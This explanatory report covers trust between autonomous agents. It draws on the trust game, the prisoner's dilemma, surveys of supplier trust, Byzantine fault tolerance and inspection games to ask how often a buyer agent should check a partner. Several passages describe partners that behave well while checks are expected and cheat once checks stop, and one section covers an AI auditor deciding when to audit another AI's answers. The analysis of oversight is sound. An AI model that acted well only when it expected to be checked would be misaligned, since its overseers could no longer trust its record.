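# Unconditional trust between autonomous systems: what it saves and what it risks

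## What does it mean for one autonomous system to trust another without conditions?

An autonomous system trusts another when it relies on that system without verifying everything it does. Researchers study such trust in multi-agent systems, in which several agents (here mostly software that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal) trade, share work or exchange information, often for different owners. An agent trusts unconditionally when it relies on a partner and makes no further checks, whatever the partner does. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about what "trust" means.

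Suppose a manufacturer runs a purchasing agent, a program that picks suppliers and places orders. A supplier's own agent offers a batch of steel bolts with a quality report. The purchasing agent can send a sample to a laboratory, compare the report with earlier deliveries, or order without reading the report. Whenever it orders, it relies on the supplier, because the factory will use the bolts, but the amount of checking can vary. Each check takes some amount of money, time or computation, written ε, and the agent checks any given order with probability p. The stakes are what the manufacturer loses if the bolts are bad. They are small if the bolts hold up office shelving and large if they hold up a crane, even when the supplier, the report and the price are the same.

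### Three definitions of trust

One tradition treats trust as a set of beliefs about the partner. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) say these are chiefly that the partner can do the task and that it will. They calculate the degree of trust by multiplying the relying agent's confidence in the partner's opportunity, ability and willingness to act. They argue against economists and game theorists who reduce trust to a single figure, the estimated probability that the partner will perform. That figure doesn't show why a partner might fail. Suppose one supplier scores 0.9 for ability and 1 for willingness, and another scores 1 for ability and 0.9 for willingness. With equal opportunity, both come out at 0.9, but better machinery would help only the first, whose ability is lower.

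In *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, Marsh (1994) represents trust as a number from −1, for complete distrust, up to but not including +1. The number can vary by situation. For example, Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane. In *Trust in multi-agent systems*, Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004) define trust as a belief that the other party will keep its word or return a favour even when it could gain by not doing so.

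Defining trust as a belief makes it hard to measure when an observer can't tell what an agent believes. Marsh's agents store trust as a number in their program, where an engineer can read it. But *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent's internal state may not be observable in any interpretable form. Its examples are people and agents built on large language models, which are programs trained to produce text.

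Experimental economists have studied trust by watching what people do. In *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) ran an experiment now called the trust game. They paired anonymous players and gave each player $10. The sender could pass any part of the money to the receiver, and the experimenters tripled whatever was passed. The receiver then decided how much to return. A purely selfish receiver would return nothing, so a purely selfish sender who foresaw this would send nothing. According to EconPort's handbook summary of the experiment, also titled *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 30 of the 32 senders passed money, and the average sent by all 32 was $5.16. Senders risked losing money, since 12 of the 28 receivers whose partners had sent more than $1 returned a dollar or nothing. Berg and colleagues had designed the experiment so that reputation,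 contracts and the threat of punishment could not explain the sending.

On this approach, trust is the risky cooperative move itself, measured by the amount sent in the trust game. Perret and colleagues object that this confuses an outcome, cooperation, with one of its causes. Cooperation can occur without trust. A sender may pass money out of generosity and expect nothing back; *Reciprocal Motives*, an analysis of the same game, lists altruism as a possible explanation alongside trust. A purchasing agent that has every batch tested, and pays in full whenever the test comes back clean, also cooperates without trusting the supplier. The trust game cannot capture this second case because the sender has no option to check.

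Castelfranchi and Falcone have a different objection, that definitions of this kind require temptation, meaning that a partner would gain by betraying instead of keeping faith. But agents also rely on one another in joint projects where neither would gain by cheating. Each agent's success still depends on the other, so it seems arbitrary to deny that trust is involved.

The remaining approach measures trust by the checking an agent skips. Part of the idea comes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who, in Marsh's summary, saw trust as a way to reduce the complexity of a world full of other people's free choices. Taddeo's *Modelling trust in artificial agents* applies the idea to software agents that buy and sell. A buyer that trusts a seller buys without the research it would otherwise have to spend time on, and does not supervise the seller afterwards. Taddeo's later *Trusting Digital Technologies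 Correctly* calls this "delegation without supervision".

Perret and colleagues propose to measure trust by how often an agent chooses not to check what its partner did, when checking costs ε. They cite a version of the trust game in which people had to pay for information about their partner's earlier conduct. Players obtained less of it than when it was free, and they checked less often in later rounds, as one would expect if trust grows with experience and leads to less checking.

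Measuring trust by how little an agent checks its partner suits software agents well, because it requires no access to their internals. An experimenter can also record checking and cooperation separately and see how one affects the other. But an agent that cheats on every deal also never checks its partner, because nothing it might learn would change its next move, and nobody would call that trust. In this report, trust therefore means relying on a partner while checking it less than one would check a stranger. An agent's beliefs about its partner may still explain why it checks less.

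### From constant checking to none

Trust in this sense comes in degrees. When p equals 1, the purchasing agent tests every batch, as it might with a new supplier. With more trust, it tests one batch in four, or one in 25, and goes back to testing every batch if one fails. This trust is conditional because the agent relies on the supplier only as long as checks or the supplier's record give it no reason to stop. Trust is unconditional when p stays at 0, so that the agent never tests a batch.

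Going from one check in 25 to none is a bigger change than it looks, because even occasional tests will eventually catch a supplier that ships bad bolts every time, and the purchasing agent can then respond. Without tests, the agent will reorder even if a bolt snaps on the factory floor, since its reliance does not depend on anything the supplier does.

Taddeo draws a comparable scale with the formula y = (1 − 2x)³, where x is the share of its resources that an agent spends on supervision or on doing the work itself, and y is the level of trust. An agent that spends nothing has y = 1, one that spends half has y = 0, and one that spends everything has y = −1, which she classes as distrust. The exponent represents factors such as urgency and the friendliness of the setting. Taddeo allows other odd exponents and does not estimate any of them from data, so the curve is best read as a ranking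 in which more supervision means less trust.

Not everyone counts the far end of the scale as trust. Marsh deliberately leaves +1 out of his range because, in his view, trust involves considering the other party, and an agent that trusts blindly no longer does so. Perret and colleagues likewise reserve the term for strategies that check at the start and relax later, which excludes an agent that always cooperates. But an agent could examine a supplier closely for a year and only then stop checking for good. Its decision would rest on plenty of consideration, though the agent could no longer change its mind. It makes sense to keep this case on the scale as the limit that conditional trust approaches. Whether or not unconditional trust is called trust, its main danger is the one Marsh describes, which is that the agent no longer considers the other party.

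People can also reach this limit without deliberately choosing it. Taddeo describes a pattern she calls "trust and forget", in which people stop noticing a technology that works and remember it only when something goes badly wrong. The owner of the purchasing agent might switch off laboratory tests to save money during a busy month and never switch them on again.

### Trustworthiness, error and betrayal

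Trust is something the relying agent does. Trustworthiness is a property of its partner, namely how likely the partner is to do what the agent counts on it to do. The two can vary independently, as an example from Taddeo shows. One customer lets her bank pay her bills automatically because she has read reviews of it, had a good impression of an employee, and seen every earlier bill paid on time. Another picks a bank indiscriminately and hands over his bills because he would rather not think about them. Both delegate without supervising, so they trust to about the same degree. If they use the same bank, its trustworthiness is also the same for both, but only the first customer has any grounds for her trust.

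Taddeo proposes calculating a software agent's trustworthiness from its record, by dividing its successful actions by its attempts at a similar goal. A supplier with 48 good batches out of 50 scores 0.96, and the purchasing agent compares this with a threshold. The score applies to one kind of task. An agent that is dependable at collecting data about a customer's purchases may be undependable at keeping the data private. Taddeo treats a high score as a guarantee of future good behaviour, but the record is only evidence of trustworthiness, and its strength depends on why the partner might fail.

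The supplier's agent might fail by honest error, for instance by attaching the report for the wrong batch or relying on a sensor that has drifted out of calibration. Or it might fail by betrayal, deliberately gaining at the expense of the agent that relied on it, for instance by substituting cheaper steel and copying out last month's figures. The loss to the manufacturer may be the same in both cases. The literature on trust has long distinguished the two. Castelfranchi and Falcone separate beliefs about a partner's competence from beliefs about its willingness. The sociologist Bernard Barber, whom Marsh discusses, separates the expectation that professionals will perform competently from the expectation that they will put our interests before their own. Barber also noticed that competence is easier to check. We can often judge it by results, but a professional usually knows much more than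 we do about his work, and we have to trust him not to use that knowledge against us.

An agent deciding how much to check a partner needs to know whether checking changes the partner's behavior. A sensor drifts at the same rate whether or not anyone tests the bolts. If errors are independent of inspection and conditions stay the same, 50 inspected batches are a fair guide to the next 50 uninspected ones. But a supplier willing to betray can deliberately build a good record by shipping 50 good batches while it expects tests, then ship bad ones as soon as the tests stop.

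### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists usually study betrayal with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In a trade, for example, the supplier can ship good bolts or poor ones, the buyer can pay in full or find a pretext to pay less, and each must act before it knows what the other has done. Ramchurn and colleagues list such defections among trading agents, including poor-quality goods, late delivery and short payment.

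Each player in the game receives R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T (the temptation payoff) and the cooperator receives S (the sucker's payoff). In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. The table shows the payoffs to the player who chooses the row. It sets R to 1 and P to 0, following Perret and colleagues; the values of T and S are illustrative.

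| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 1 | S = −0.5 |
| **Player defects** | T = 1.5 | P = 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. Two players who reason this way both defect and earn nothing, when they could have earned 1 each by cooperating.

Repetition can make cooperation the better policy, because a player can now base its next move on its partner's last one. The simplest strategy that does this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability w, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w). Against a tit-for-tat buyer, a supplier that always defects gets 1.5 in the first round and 0 in every later one, while a supplier that always cooperates gets 1 in every round. Cooperation therefore earns more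 on average when w exceeds one third. When w is 0.98, the average game lasts 50 rounds, and cooperation earns an average of 50 against 1.5 for defection. It matters that neither side knows which round will be the last, because in a known last round the supplier has no future trade to lose and is again tempted to defect.

Tit-for-tat also did well in practice, winning the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around the repeated prisoner's dilemma, as Ramchurn and colleagues recount. They also describe a simulated market, built by Wu and Sun, in which buyers and sellers adapted to each other. When the buyers always cooperated, the sellers learned to exploit them. The buyers then learned to play tit-for-tat, and the sellers began to cooperate because this now earned them more.

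Repetition works like this only if the buyer can recognise its partner, and if it finds out what the partner did and acts on it. Ramchurn and colleagues warn that in an open system an agent can sell poor goods, leave once it has its money, and come back under a new identity. Repetition also doesn't protect a buyer that cooperates unconditionally. The supplier in the example can defect against it every time and earn 75 over 50 rounds, compared with 50 for dealing honestly.

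Standard treatments of tit-for-tat assume that the player learns the partner's last move at no cost. In the bolt trade, a buyer playing tit-for-tat would have to test every batch and so pay ε in every round, even when the supplier had behaved perfectly. Constant checking also makes tit-for-tat unforgiving of honest mistakes. Perret and colleagues show that when two such players meet, a single mistaken defection is enough to break up their cooperation, because the partner sees it and retaliates. A buyer that had skipped the test in that round would have missed the mistake and kept trading.

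## Which costs does trust save?

Tests are only part of what an order costs the purchasing agent. It also has to find a supplier, agree terms and, if a batch is bad, settle who pays. Economists call such expenses transaction costs. Dyer and Chu (1997), in *The Economic Value of Trust in Supplier-Buyer Relations*, divide them into search, contracting, monitoring and enforcement. For software agents, a convenient grouping is negotiation (agreeing terms and later arguing about them), exploration (finding and trying partners) and evaluation (checking what a partner delivered).

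### Negotiation

Suppose the purchasing agent and the supplier's agent have never traded. They haggle over the price, each starting with a figure it doesn't expect to get, and agree on terms such as the grade of steel and the delivery date. The buyer asks for safeguards, perhaps a deposit it can keep if the bolts fail, and the supplier asks for part of the payment in advance. Then they negotiate contingencies, such as what happens to the price if steel becomes 20% more expensive, or who bears the loss if a port closes. Ten events that may or may not happen can combine in 1,024 ways, and a contract that settled everything beforehand would need an answer for each.

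Trust lets the two sides leave much of this open. Dyer and Chu argue that a party that expects a fair division of the gains doesn't have to plan for every contingency, because it expects its partner to agree to reasonable adjustments when conditions change. They contrast "spot equity", where each deal has to be fair by itself, with "serial equity", where fairness only has to hold over a run of deals. A supplier that absorbs a rise in steel prices this month can count on the buyer to make it up later. Arguments after delivery also get shorter, since each side assumes the other acted in good faith. The purchasing agent could therefore accept the first reasonable price, do without the deposit, and discuss port closures only if one happens.

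The two agents would still have to exchange some information. However much they trust each other, the supplier needs to know whether the factory uses 8 mm or 10 mm bolts, and even an honest supplier will ship the wrong size if the order is vague. The open terms let an honest partner adjust sensibly, but they also let a dishonest one charge more or deliver less without breaking any agreement.

### Evidence from firms

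The evidence that trust lowers negotiation costs comes mostly from surveys of companies. Zaheer, McEvily and Perrone (1998), in *Does trust matter?*, studied 107 relationships between buyers and suppliers in electrical equipment manufacturing. They distinguished trust between individuals from the trust that members of one firm collectively place in another firm. They related both kinds to negotiation costs, conflict and performance using a structural equation model, which estimates several linked relationships at once. They found that the two kinds of trust were distinct and played different roles in negotiation, but their hypotheses about performance received only partial support.

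*Interorganizational Trust* (Zaheer and Harris, 2006), a later review, reports that the 1998 study found trust between firms was associated with better performance, measured by how far the relationship met its goals. The study did not find that trust between individuals reduced conflict between their firms. Gulati and Sytch (2008) cite it among those that relate trust to lower negotiation costs. The distinction between trust in a firm and trust in an individual could matter for software too, because a purchasing agent may deal with one particular agent for years or with whichever agent the supplier is running that day.

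Dyer and Chu's 1997 paper gives more detailed figures from 453 relationships between suppliers and eight carmakers: 135 in the United States, 101 in Japan and 217 in Korea. One executive at each supplier rated the carmaker from 1 to 7 on how fairly it treated the supplier, its reputation for keeping promises, and whether it would take unfair advantage if it could. The executive also estimated what share of face-to-face time with the carmaker was spent negotiating prices and contracts, and what share was spent assigning blame for problems. Dyer and Chu used the sum of the two shares as their measure of transaction costs.

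These activities took up 47% of face-to-face time at the least trusted carmaker and about 21% at the two most trusted, one American and one Japanese. Dyer and Chu also divided the value of the parts each carmaker bought by the number of people it employed to buy them, including lawyers and support staff. By this measure, the least trusted carmaker's purchasing costs were more than twice those of the other American firms and several times those of the most trusted Japanese one. *The Role of Trustworthiness in Reducing Transaction Costs and Improving Performance*, their 2003 article, covers 344 relationships and reports a fivefold gap between the least and most trusted carmakers.

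Those comparisons are between the extremes among eight companies. Across all 453 relationships, the correlation between trust and the share of time spent bargaining and blaming was −0.18, so differences in trust accounted for about 3% of the variation. The link was much stronger in the United States (−0.45) than in Korea (−0.12), and in Japan (−0.08) it was too weak to distinguish from chance. Dyer and Chu suggest that Japanese suppliers may have differed too little in trust to reveal an effect. One Korean carmaker also bought a lot per employee although its suppliers didn't trust it much, so trust can't be the only thing that makes purchasing efficient.

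All of this evidence is correlational. Trust may shorten negotiations, but a carmaker that haggles over every part and blames its suppliers for every fault will probably lose their trust, and the survey would show the same pattern. As Zaheer and Harris note, Dyer and Chu acknowledge that the causation could run the other way or in both directions. Each executive also supplied both the trust ratings and the estimates of time, so one who resented a carmaker might have understated the trust and overstated the time. The staffing figures are less open to this objection, but they describe only eight firms.

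Dyer and Chu measured suppliers' trust in carmakers, so the carmaker with low purchasing costs was the trusted party. In the bolt trade, the similar saving would go to a purchasing agent whose suppliers expect it to pay in full and on time. An agent that wants to spend less on negotiations may gain as much from being trustworthy as from trusting its suppliers.

The saving also seems to depend on which kind of failure the trusting party no longer worries about. In *Competence- and Integrity-Based Trust in Interorganizational Relationships*, Connelly, Crook and colleagues (2018) combined 150 samples covering 37,366 relationships between organisations. They separated trust in a partner's competence, which concerns honest failure, from trust in its integrity, which concerns betrayal. Once a relationship was under way, both were associated with lower costs. Before that, trust in integrity was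 associated with lower contracting costs, and trust in competence with higher ones. Overall, they estimate that trust in integrity is about ten times as effective as trust in competence at reducing transaction costs.

Connelly and colleagues explain the difference by what a contract is for. A firm that believes its partner is honest has less need for protection against cheating, and a long list of penalties might even offend. Believing that the partner is skilled doesn't reduce that need, and it encourages the firm to give the partner more kinds of work, each with technical details to write down. The explanation is plausible, though the measures behind it are rough. Many of the underlying studies recorded how detailed a contract was, but a detailed contract isn't always expensive to negotiate. Connelly and colleagues also counted the length of a relationship as a sign of trust in competence,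 whereas Zaheer and Harris cite studies that found no connection between length and trust.

If the result carries over to software, a good delivery record may save less bargaining than one would expect. Taddeo's score, the share of attempts that succeeded, is mainly evidence that a supplier can make good bolts. To drop the deposit and the penalty clauses, the purchasing agent needs reason to think the supplier won't exploit their absence. That kind of trust is also easier to lose. Connelly and colleagues cite experiments in which people took one dishonest act as proof of a dishonest character but did not take one poor performance as proof of incompetence. One of the studies that Zaheer and Harris review also found that building trust took significant resources, which should be subtracted from whatever the firm later saves.

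### Exploration

An agent without a supplier has to find candidates and learn what they are like. Ramchurn and colleagues describe how software agents do this, either by trading with each candidate several times or by asking other agents about their experience. Trying ten suppliers with five batches each takes 50 orders, some of which will go to bad suppliers. Asking other agents is cheaper, but the agent then has to work out whether they are honest. Once it trusts a supplier, it can order from that supplier again without placing trial orders or checking informants.

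However, an agent that stops looking for other partners never learns of a better one. Suppose that trying a new supplier costs $500 and has a one-in-ten chance of saving $20 a batch. If the factory will buy only 50 more batches, the possible saving is $1,000, worth $100 on average, so the purchasing agent should stay with its current supplier. If the factory will buy 500 more, the possible saving is $10,000, worth $1,000 on average, so the agent should try the new one. Stopping the search therefore costs the most in long relationships, where repetition also makes cooperation worthwhile.

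The agent is unlikely to notice this loss, because once it stops exploring, it sees only satisfactory deliveries from its current supplier and learns nothing about what others could offer. By contrast, if untested bolts are bad, one may eventually snap, and somebody in the factory will see it. The loss can occur without any error or betrayal, since even an honest and careful supplier can be more expensive than a rival the agent has never tried.

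Promise Theory describes another drawback of relying on a single partner. Mark Burgess and others use this framework to analyse systems of agents that no central controller can command. Its basic rule is that an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour. Burgess (2026) concludes in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* that an agent relying on someone else's promise is responsible for having other sources in case the promise fails. An agent without them has "effectively promised away its own independence". A purchasing agent could meet this responsibility by giving a second supplier a small share of its orders. It would then have a fallback and something to compare the main supplier with, but it would have to manage two relationships.

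Shopping around can damage trust, however. One supplier told Dyer and Chu that the least trusted carmaker had sent the supplier's confidential blueprints to rival suppliers to see whether they could make the part for less. The carmaker defended this as competitive bidding, but the supplier responded by taking its new designs to a carmaker it trusted more. Across the sample, suppliers that trusted a carmaker more also shared more confidential information with it. A buyer that keeps its suppliers' trust may therefore hear about some improvements without searching, but only those its own suppliers think of.

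There is much less evidence about how much trust reduces the work of searching for partners. Dyer and Chu left search out of their survey measure because they studied existing relationships. Connelly and colleagues left it out because they think two organisations can't trust each other until they have found each other as partners. The carmakers' purchasing staff did look for new suppliers, but the staffing figures don't separate that work from contracting and monitoring.

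### Evaluation

To check a delivery, the purchasing agent has to take a sample, have it tested, compare the result with the order and decide whether any difference matters. If each check costs ε and the agent checks a share p of the batches, the average cost per batch is p times ε. Trust lowers p, and it may also lower ε, since Connelly and colleagues expect audits of a trusted partner to be less thorough as well as less frequent.

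Suppose a test costs $40 and the factory buys 100 batches. Testing all of them costs $4,000, testing one in four costs $1,000, and testing one in 25 costs $160. By testing one in 25, the agent gets 96% of the possible saving while its trust is still conditional. Dropping the last four tests would save only another $160. Whether that is worth it depends on the stakes, which the next section adds to the calculation.

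An agent can't always check everything its partner does, however hard it tries. Burgess applies the signal-processing theorem that an observer must sample a signal at more than twice its highest frequency to reconstruct it fully. To follow everything a partner does, an agent would have to look about twice as often as the partner can act. In a network of equally fast agents that all watch one another, each would have to be twice as fast as the rest, which is impossible, so they have to accept some gaps in what they know about each other.

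Burgess treats trust as a policy for deciding how large those gaps should be. In his account, trust has two parts. The first is an assessment, based on past dealings and reputation, of whether a provider will keep its promise. The second is the rate at which the receiver then checks up on it. He links them with the formula

v = √(2(V_R − V_S − risk)/ρ)

where v is the checking rate and V_S is the receiver's assessment of the provider. V_R is the receiver's assessment of its own effort in accepting the promise, which serves as a yardstick. The parameter ρ represents how much effort checking involves, and "risk" is the amount of exposure that the receiver decides to accept. The work spent on checking is ½ρv².

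When ρ = 1 and the gap between V_R and V_S is 8, a receiver that accepts no risk checks at a rate of 4 and does 8 units of work. If it accepts a risk of 6, it checks at a rate of 2 and does 2 units of work. If it accepts a risk of 8, it stops checking. It also stops checking if the provider's score rises to match the yardstick, which is safer because the receiver then has a reason to expect the provider to keep its promise.

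The formula neatly expresses the idea of trust as saved overhead, but an engineer can't use it to decide how often to test bolts. Burgess derives it by analogy with energy in physics and leaves its units arbitrary. Because of that analogy, halving the checking rate cuts the calculated work to a quarter, whereas halving the number of $40 laboratory tests only halves the bill. The formula also has no separate term for betrayal, so a supplier with a faulty sensor and one that cheats could receive the same score.

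Burgess adds that how much an agent should trust depends partly on its resources. A battery-powered vehicle has to ration the energy it spends monitoring others, while a service in a data centre with a steady power supply can monitor its neighbours much more closely. The two might therefore reasonably check the same partner to different degrees.

### The price of distrust in fault-tolerant computing

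In one branch of computing, engineers can calculate exactly how many extra computers distrust requires. Many services keep copies of the same data on several computers so that they can still run if some of the computers fail. The copies have to agree on the order of incoming requests, or two copies of the factory's accounts could show different balances. The number of copies needed depends on what a faulty computer might do and on how many faulty computers the system must tolerate, a number engineers write as f.

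If faulty computers only crash, meaning that they stop and send nothing, a system usually needs 2f + 1 computers to tolerate f faulty ones. It can't wait for every computer to answer, because f may have stopped, so it goes ahead once f + 1 have recorded a request. Those f + 1 are a majority, and any two majorities share at least one computer. Since no computer sends false information, the shared one reliably passes on what the earlier majority decided.

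Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, considered computers that may do anything, including sending different messages to different recipients. They compared these computers to generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. Three generals can't reliably agree if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders a lieutenant to attack, and the other lieutenant reports that his own order was to retreat. Either the commander or the other lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. In general, tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. Fewer are enough if the generals can sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge and can tell when a message is missing.

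*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a protocol for networks such as the internet, where a silent computer may be faulty or merely slow. Tolerating f faulty computers in this setting requires 3f + 1 computers in total, even with cryptographic protection for messages. The system has to proceed after hearing from 2f + 1 of them, and f of those may be lying. Any two groups of 2f + 1 share at least f + 1 computers, so at least one of these is honest.

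The table shows this for one fault and for three. The message counts cover traffic between the copies for a single request when nothing goes wrong and a leader is already in place. With n copies, a typical crash-tolerant protocol uses 3(n − 1) messages, because the leader sends out the request, the others reply, and the leader announces the result. Castro and Liskov's protocol uses 2n(n − 1), because the copies also have to check with one another that they agree.

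| Faults tolerated | What a faulty computer may do | Copies | Copies that must agree | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 1 | Crash | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| f = 1 | Lie | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| f = 3 | Crash | 7 | 4 | 18 |
| f = 3 | Lie | 10 | 7 | 180 |

Trusting the computers not to send false messages therefore saves one computer in four when f = 1, and three in ten when f = 3. The saving in messages is larger and grows with the size of the system. But if one computer in the system that relies on this trust does send false messages, the others may accept contradictory records without detecting the conflict.

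Extra messages don't always slow a service much. Castro and Liskov built a file system on their protocol and found it only 3% slower than a standard one with no copies. When distrust adds so little delay, there is little reason to do without it in a system that handles money.

The 3f + 1 rule covers both malfunction and malice, so the engineers don't have to know why a computer sends false messages. But they do have to set f, the number of faulty computers the system can tolerate, high enough. If all the copies run the same program, one flaw could corrupt more than f of them at once. The protocol also protects only the agreement between copies. If a supplier submits a false quality report on a batch of bolts, the working copies will all record it, so somebody still has to test the bolts.

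### Language-model teams

Developers have to measure these costs for teams of language-model agents. The AI company Anthropic (2025) reported in *How we built our multi-agent research system* that its single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as ordinary chats, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and customers usually pay by the token. These figures don't measure the overhead of coordination alone, because they include the useful research that the agents did in parallel, and people may give teams harder tasks than they give a single agent. To find the overhead, an experimenter would have to separate the tokens agents use for the task itself from those they use to agree who does what and to check each other's results.

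None of the studies described here measured whether trust reduces negotiation between AI agents. In an escape-room experiment described later, language-model agents checked a reliable teammate less, but this saved evaluation rather than negotiation. The studies of firms do concern negotiation, but the negotiators were people, who can take offence at a penalty clause and may get tired of haggling. A software agent instructed to get the lowest price might keep making counteroffers even to a partner it trusts.

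An experiment could settle fairly directly which costs trust saves. Pairs of agents would negotiate similar deals, some after a history of honest trade and others as strangers, and the experimenter would count the offers, safeguards and tokens each pair needed to reach agreement. The experimenter would also have to compare prices, since an agent that accepts the first offer saves tokens but may pay too much.

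## How much checking is worth paying for?

Whether the purchasing agent should drop its last four tests per 100 batches depends on what those tests prevent. If the supplier only makes mistakes, a test is useful when it catches a bad batch before the factory uses it. If the supplier can cheat, the prospect of a test may deter it, so a test can be worth buying even when it will almost certainly find nothing.

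### A partner that only makes mistakes

Let q be the probability that a batch is bad and L the loss if the factory uses it. Assume for now that a test always finds the fault in time. Testing a batch then saves qL on average, so it pays when

qL > ε

We measure costs in tests, so ε = 1 and each unit is worth $40. Suppose one batch in 50 is bad (q = 0.02). If the bolts hold up office shelving and L is 40 ($1,600), the expected loss is 0.8, which is less than the price of a test, so the agent should not check. If they hold up a crane and L is 400, the expected loss is 8 and the agent should check. The break-even point is L = 50.

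Under this rule, an agent should test either every batch for a given use or none, because each is equally likely to be bad. Testing one crane batch in four would give up three quarters of the benefit. For the shelving bolts, unconditional trust is the cheapest policy as long as q stays at 0.02. But an agent that never tests can't tell whether q has risen, and above 0.025 the shelving bolts would need testing too. A few tests may be worth buying to monitor q, even if the faults they catch wouldn't justify their price.

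Checking good work can cost more than the test itself. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a pair of AI programs, one that answers questions and one that decides whether to audit the answers. The auditor incurs an extra penalty whenever it audits an answer that was fine. In the bolt trade, the equivalent could be the delay to a good batch while the laboratory tests it. If the delay costs F, testing is worthwhile only when qL > ε + (1 − q)F. For the crane bolts, a delay costing 8 units would make testing a waste, because the right-hand side would be 8.84, which is more than qL.

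### A partner that can choose to betray

Game theorists study deliberate cheating with the inspection game, in which one player decides whether to inspect and the other whether to break the rules. Its applications include arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion, as von Stengel (2014) notes. Suppose the supplier gains g by betraying unnoticed and loses f if the buyer catches it, compared with dealing honestly. If the buyer checks with probability p, betrayal earns the supplier (1 − p)g − pf on average. This is zero or less when

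p ≥ g/(g + f)

With g = 10 and f = 90, the buyer has to test one batch in ten, which saves 90% of the cost of testing them all. With g = 90 and the same penalty, it has to test one in two. At exactly these rates the supplier is indifferent between cheating and honesty, so a careful buyer would test slightly more often. It should also choose the batches at random, because a supplier that knows the buyer tests every tenth batch can cheat on the other nine.

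The deterrent rate depends on what the supplier stands to gain and lose, not on what the buyer stands to lose. Substituting cheaper steel saves the supplier the same amount whether the bolts go into a shelf or a crane. The buyer's loss matters only in deciding whether deterrence is worth paying for. The table compares the two rules, with ε = 1, q = 0.02 and f = 90.

| Buyer's loss (L) | Supplier's gain (g) | Batches to test if the supplier only errs | Batches to test if the supplier only cheats |
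|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | None | 1 in 10 |
| 400 | 10 | All | 1 in 10 |
| 400 | 90 | All | 1 in 2 |

For shelving bolts, testing costs more than it saves if the only risk is mistakes, but it is well worth paying for if the supplier might cheat, because spending 0.1 per batch prevents a loss of 40. For crane bolts, the testing rate that deters cheating is far too low to protect against mistakes, since nine out of ten bad batches would still get through. If a supplier might both cheat and make mistakes, the buyer should use the higher of the two rates.

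Some partners would stay honest without any checks. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports a field experiment that varied how closely an employer monitored its staff. A significant fraction of employees took advantage of weaker monitoring, but a substantial proportion didn't respond to it, and the difference was related to how well employees thought the employer treated them. A buyer that can't tell which suppliers would cheat can still compare the average costs. If a share h of suppliers would cheat whenever nobody checked, never testing shelving bolts would lose the buyer an average of 40 × h per batch, while deterrence costs 0.1. Deterrence is cheaper if more than one supplier in 400 would cheat.

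### When the buyer can't commit

The deterrent rate works only if the supplier expects the buyer to keep to it. Suppose instead that both decide batch by batch and neither can commit in advance. If the buyer never tests, the supplier gains by cheating. If the supplier cheats, the buyer should test. If the buyer tests, the supplier should be honest. But testing a supplier that is certain to be honest wastes ε, so the buyer stops, and the supplier can profit from cheating again.

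The game therefore has only a mixed equilibrium, in which each side randomises at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. Rauhut and Junker (2009) derive both rates in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. In the terms used here, the buyer tests at the deterrent rate, g/(g + f). The supplier cheats on a share ε/L of batches, because at that rate the average loss from an untested batch equals the price of a test. That share is one batch in 40 for the shelving bolts and one in 400 for the crane bolts.

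Those betrayal rates wipe out the buyer's saving, even though they look tolerable. With shelving bolts and g = 10, the buyer spends an average of 0.1 per batch on tests. One batch in 40 is bad, and the buyer loses 40 on each bad batch it doesn't test, which averages 0.9 per batch. The total is 1 per batch, the same as the cost of testing everything. The result is the same at any stakes above ε, because in equilibrium the buyer does equally well whether it tests or not.

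The supplier's penalty doesn't appear in ε/L either. If f rose from 90 to 990, the buyer could cut its tests from one in ten to one in 100, and the supplier would cheat as often as before. Rauhut and Junker tested this prediction on 196 people in a laboratory in Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Then, over 30 rounds, half of them could steal from one another, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each potential thief had an inspector, who could pay 5 points to check for theft and received 10 for catching one. The penalty was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half, and the experimenters varied which came first.

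In theory, the higher penalty should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left thefts at 50%. In fact both fell, and thefts fell more. The inspectors cut back less than the theory predicts, so thieves could expect to lose by stealing. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works as a deterrent because people are not perfectly rational. It is unclear whether software agents would behave the same way. Agarwal and colleagues expect a similar problem when developers train AI programs, because harsher penalties for wrong answers give the auditor less reason to audit. They also show that learning programs generally do not settle into the mixed equilibrium.

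### Making the commitment credible

A buyer that can announce a testing rate and stick to it does much better. Kroer (2022) gives an example in the lecture note *Stackelberg equilibrium and Security Games*, where undetected cheating costs the inspector 10 and an inspection costs 1. Without commitment, the inspector checks one time in ten, the other side cheats one time in five, and the inspector loses 2 on average. If the inspector commits to the same rate in advance, the other side doesn't cheat and the inspector loses only 0.1. In the bolt trade, commitment cuts the buyer's cost from 1 per batch to 0.1 without any extra tests. More generally, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) show in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that the range of payoffs open to a player who commits first is at least as high as the range without commitment.

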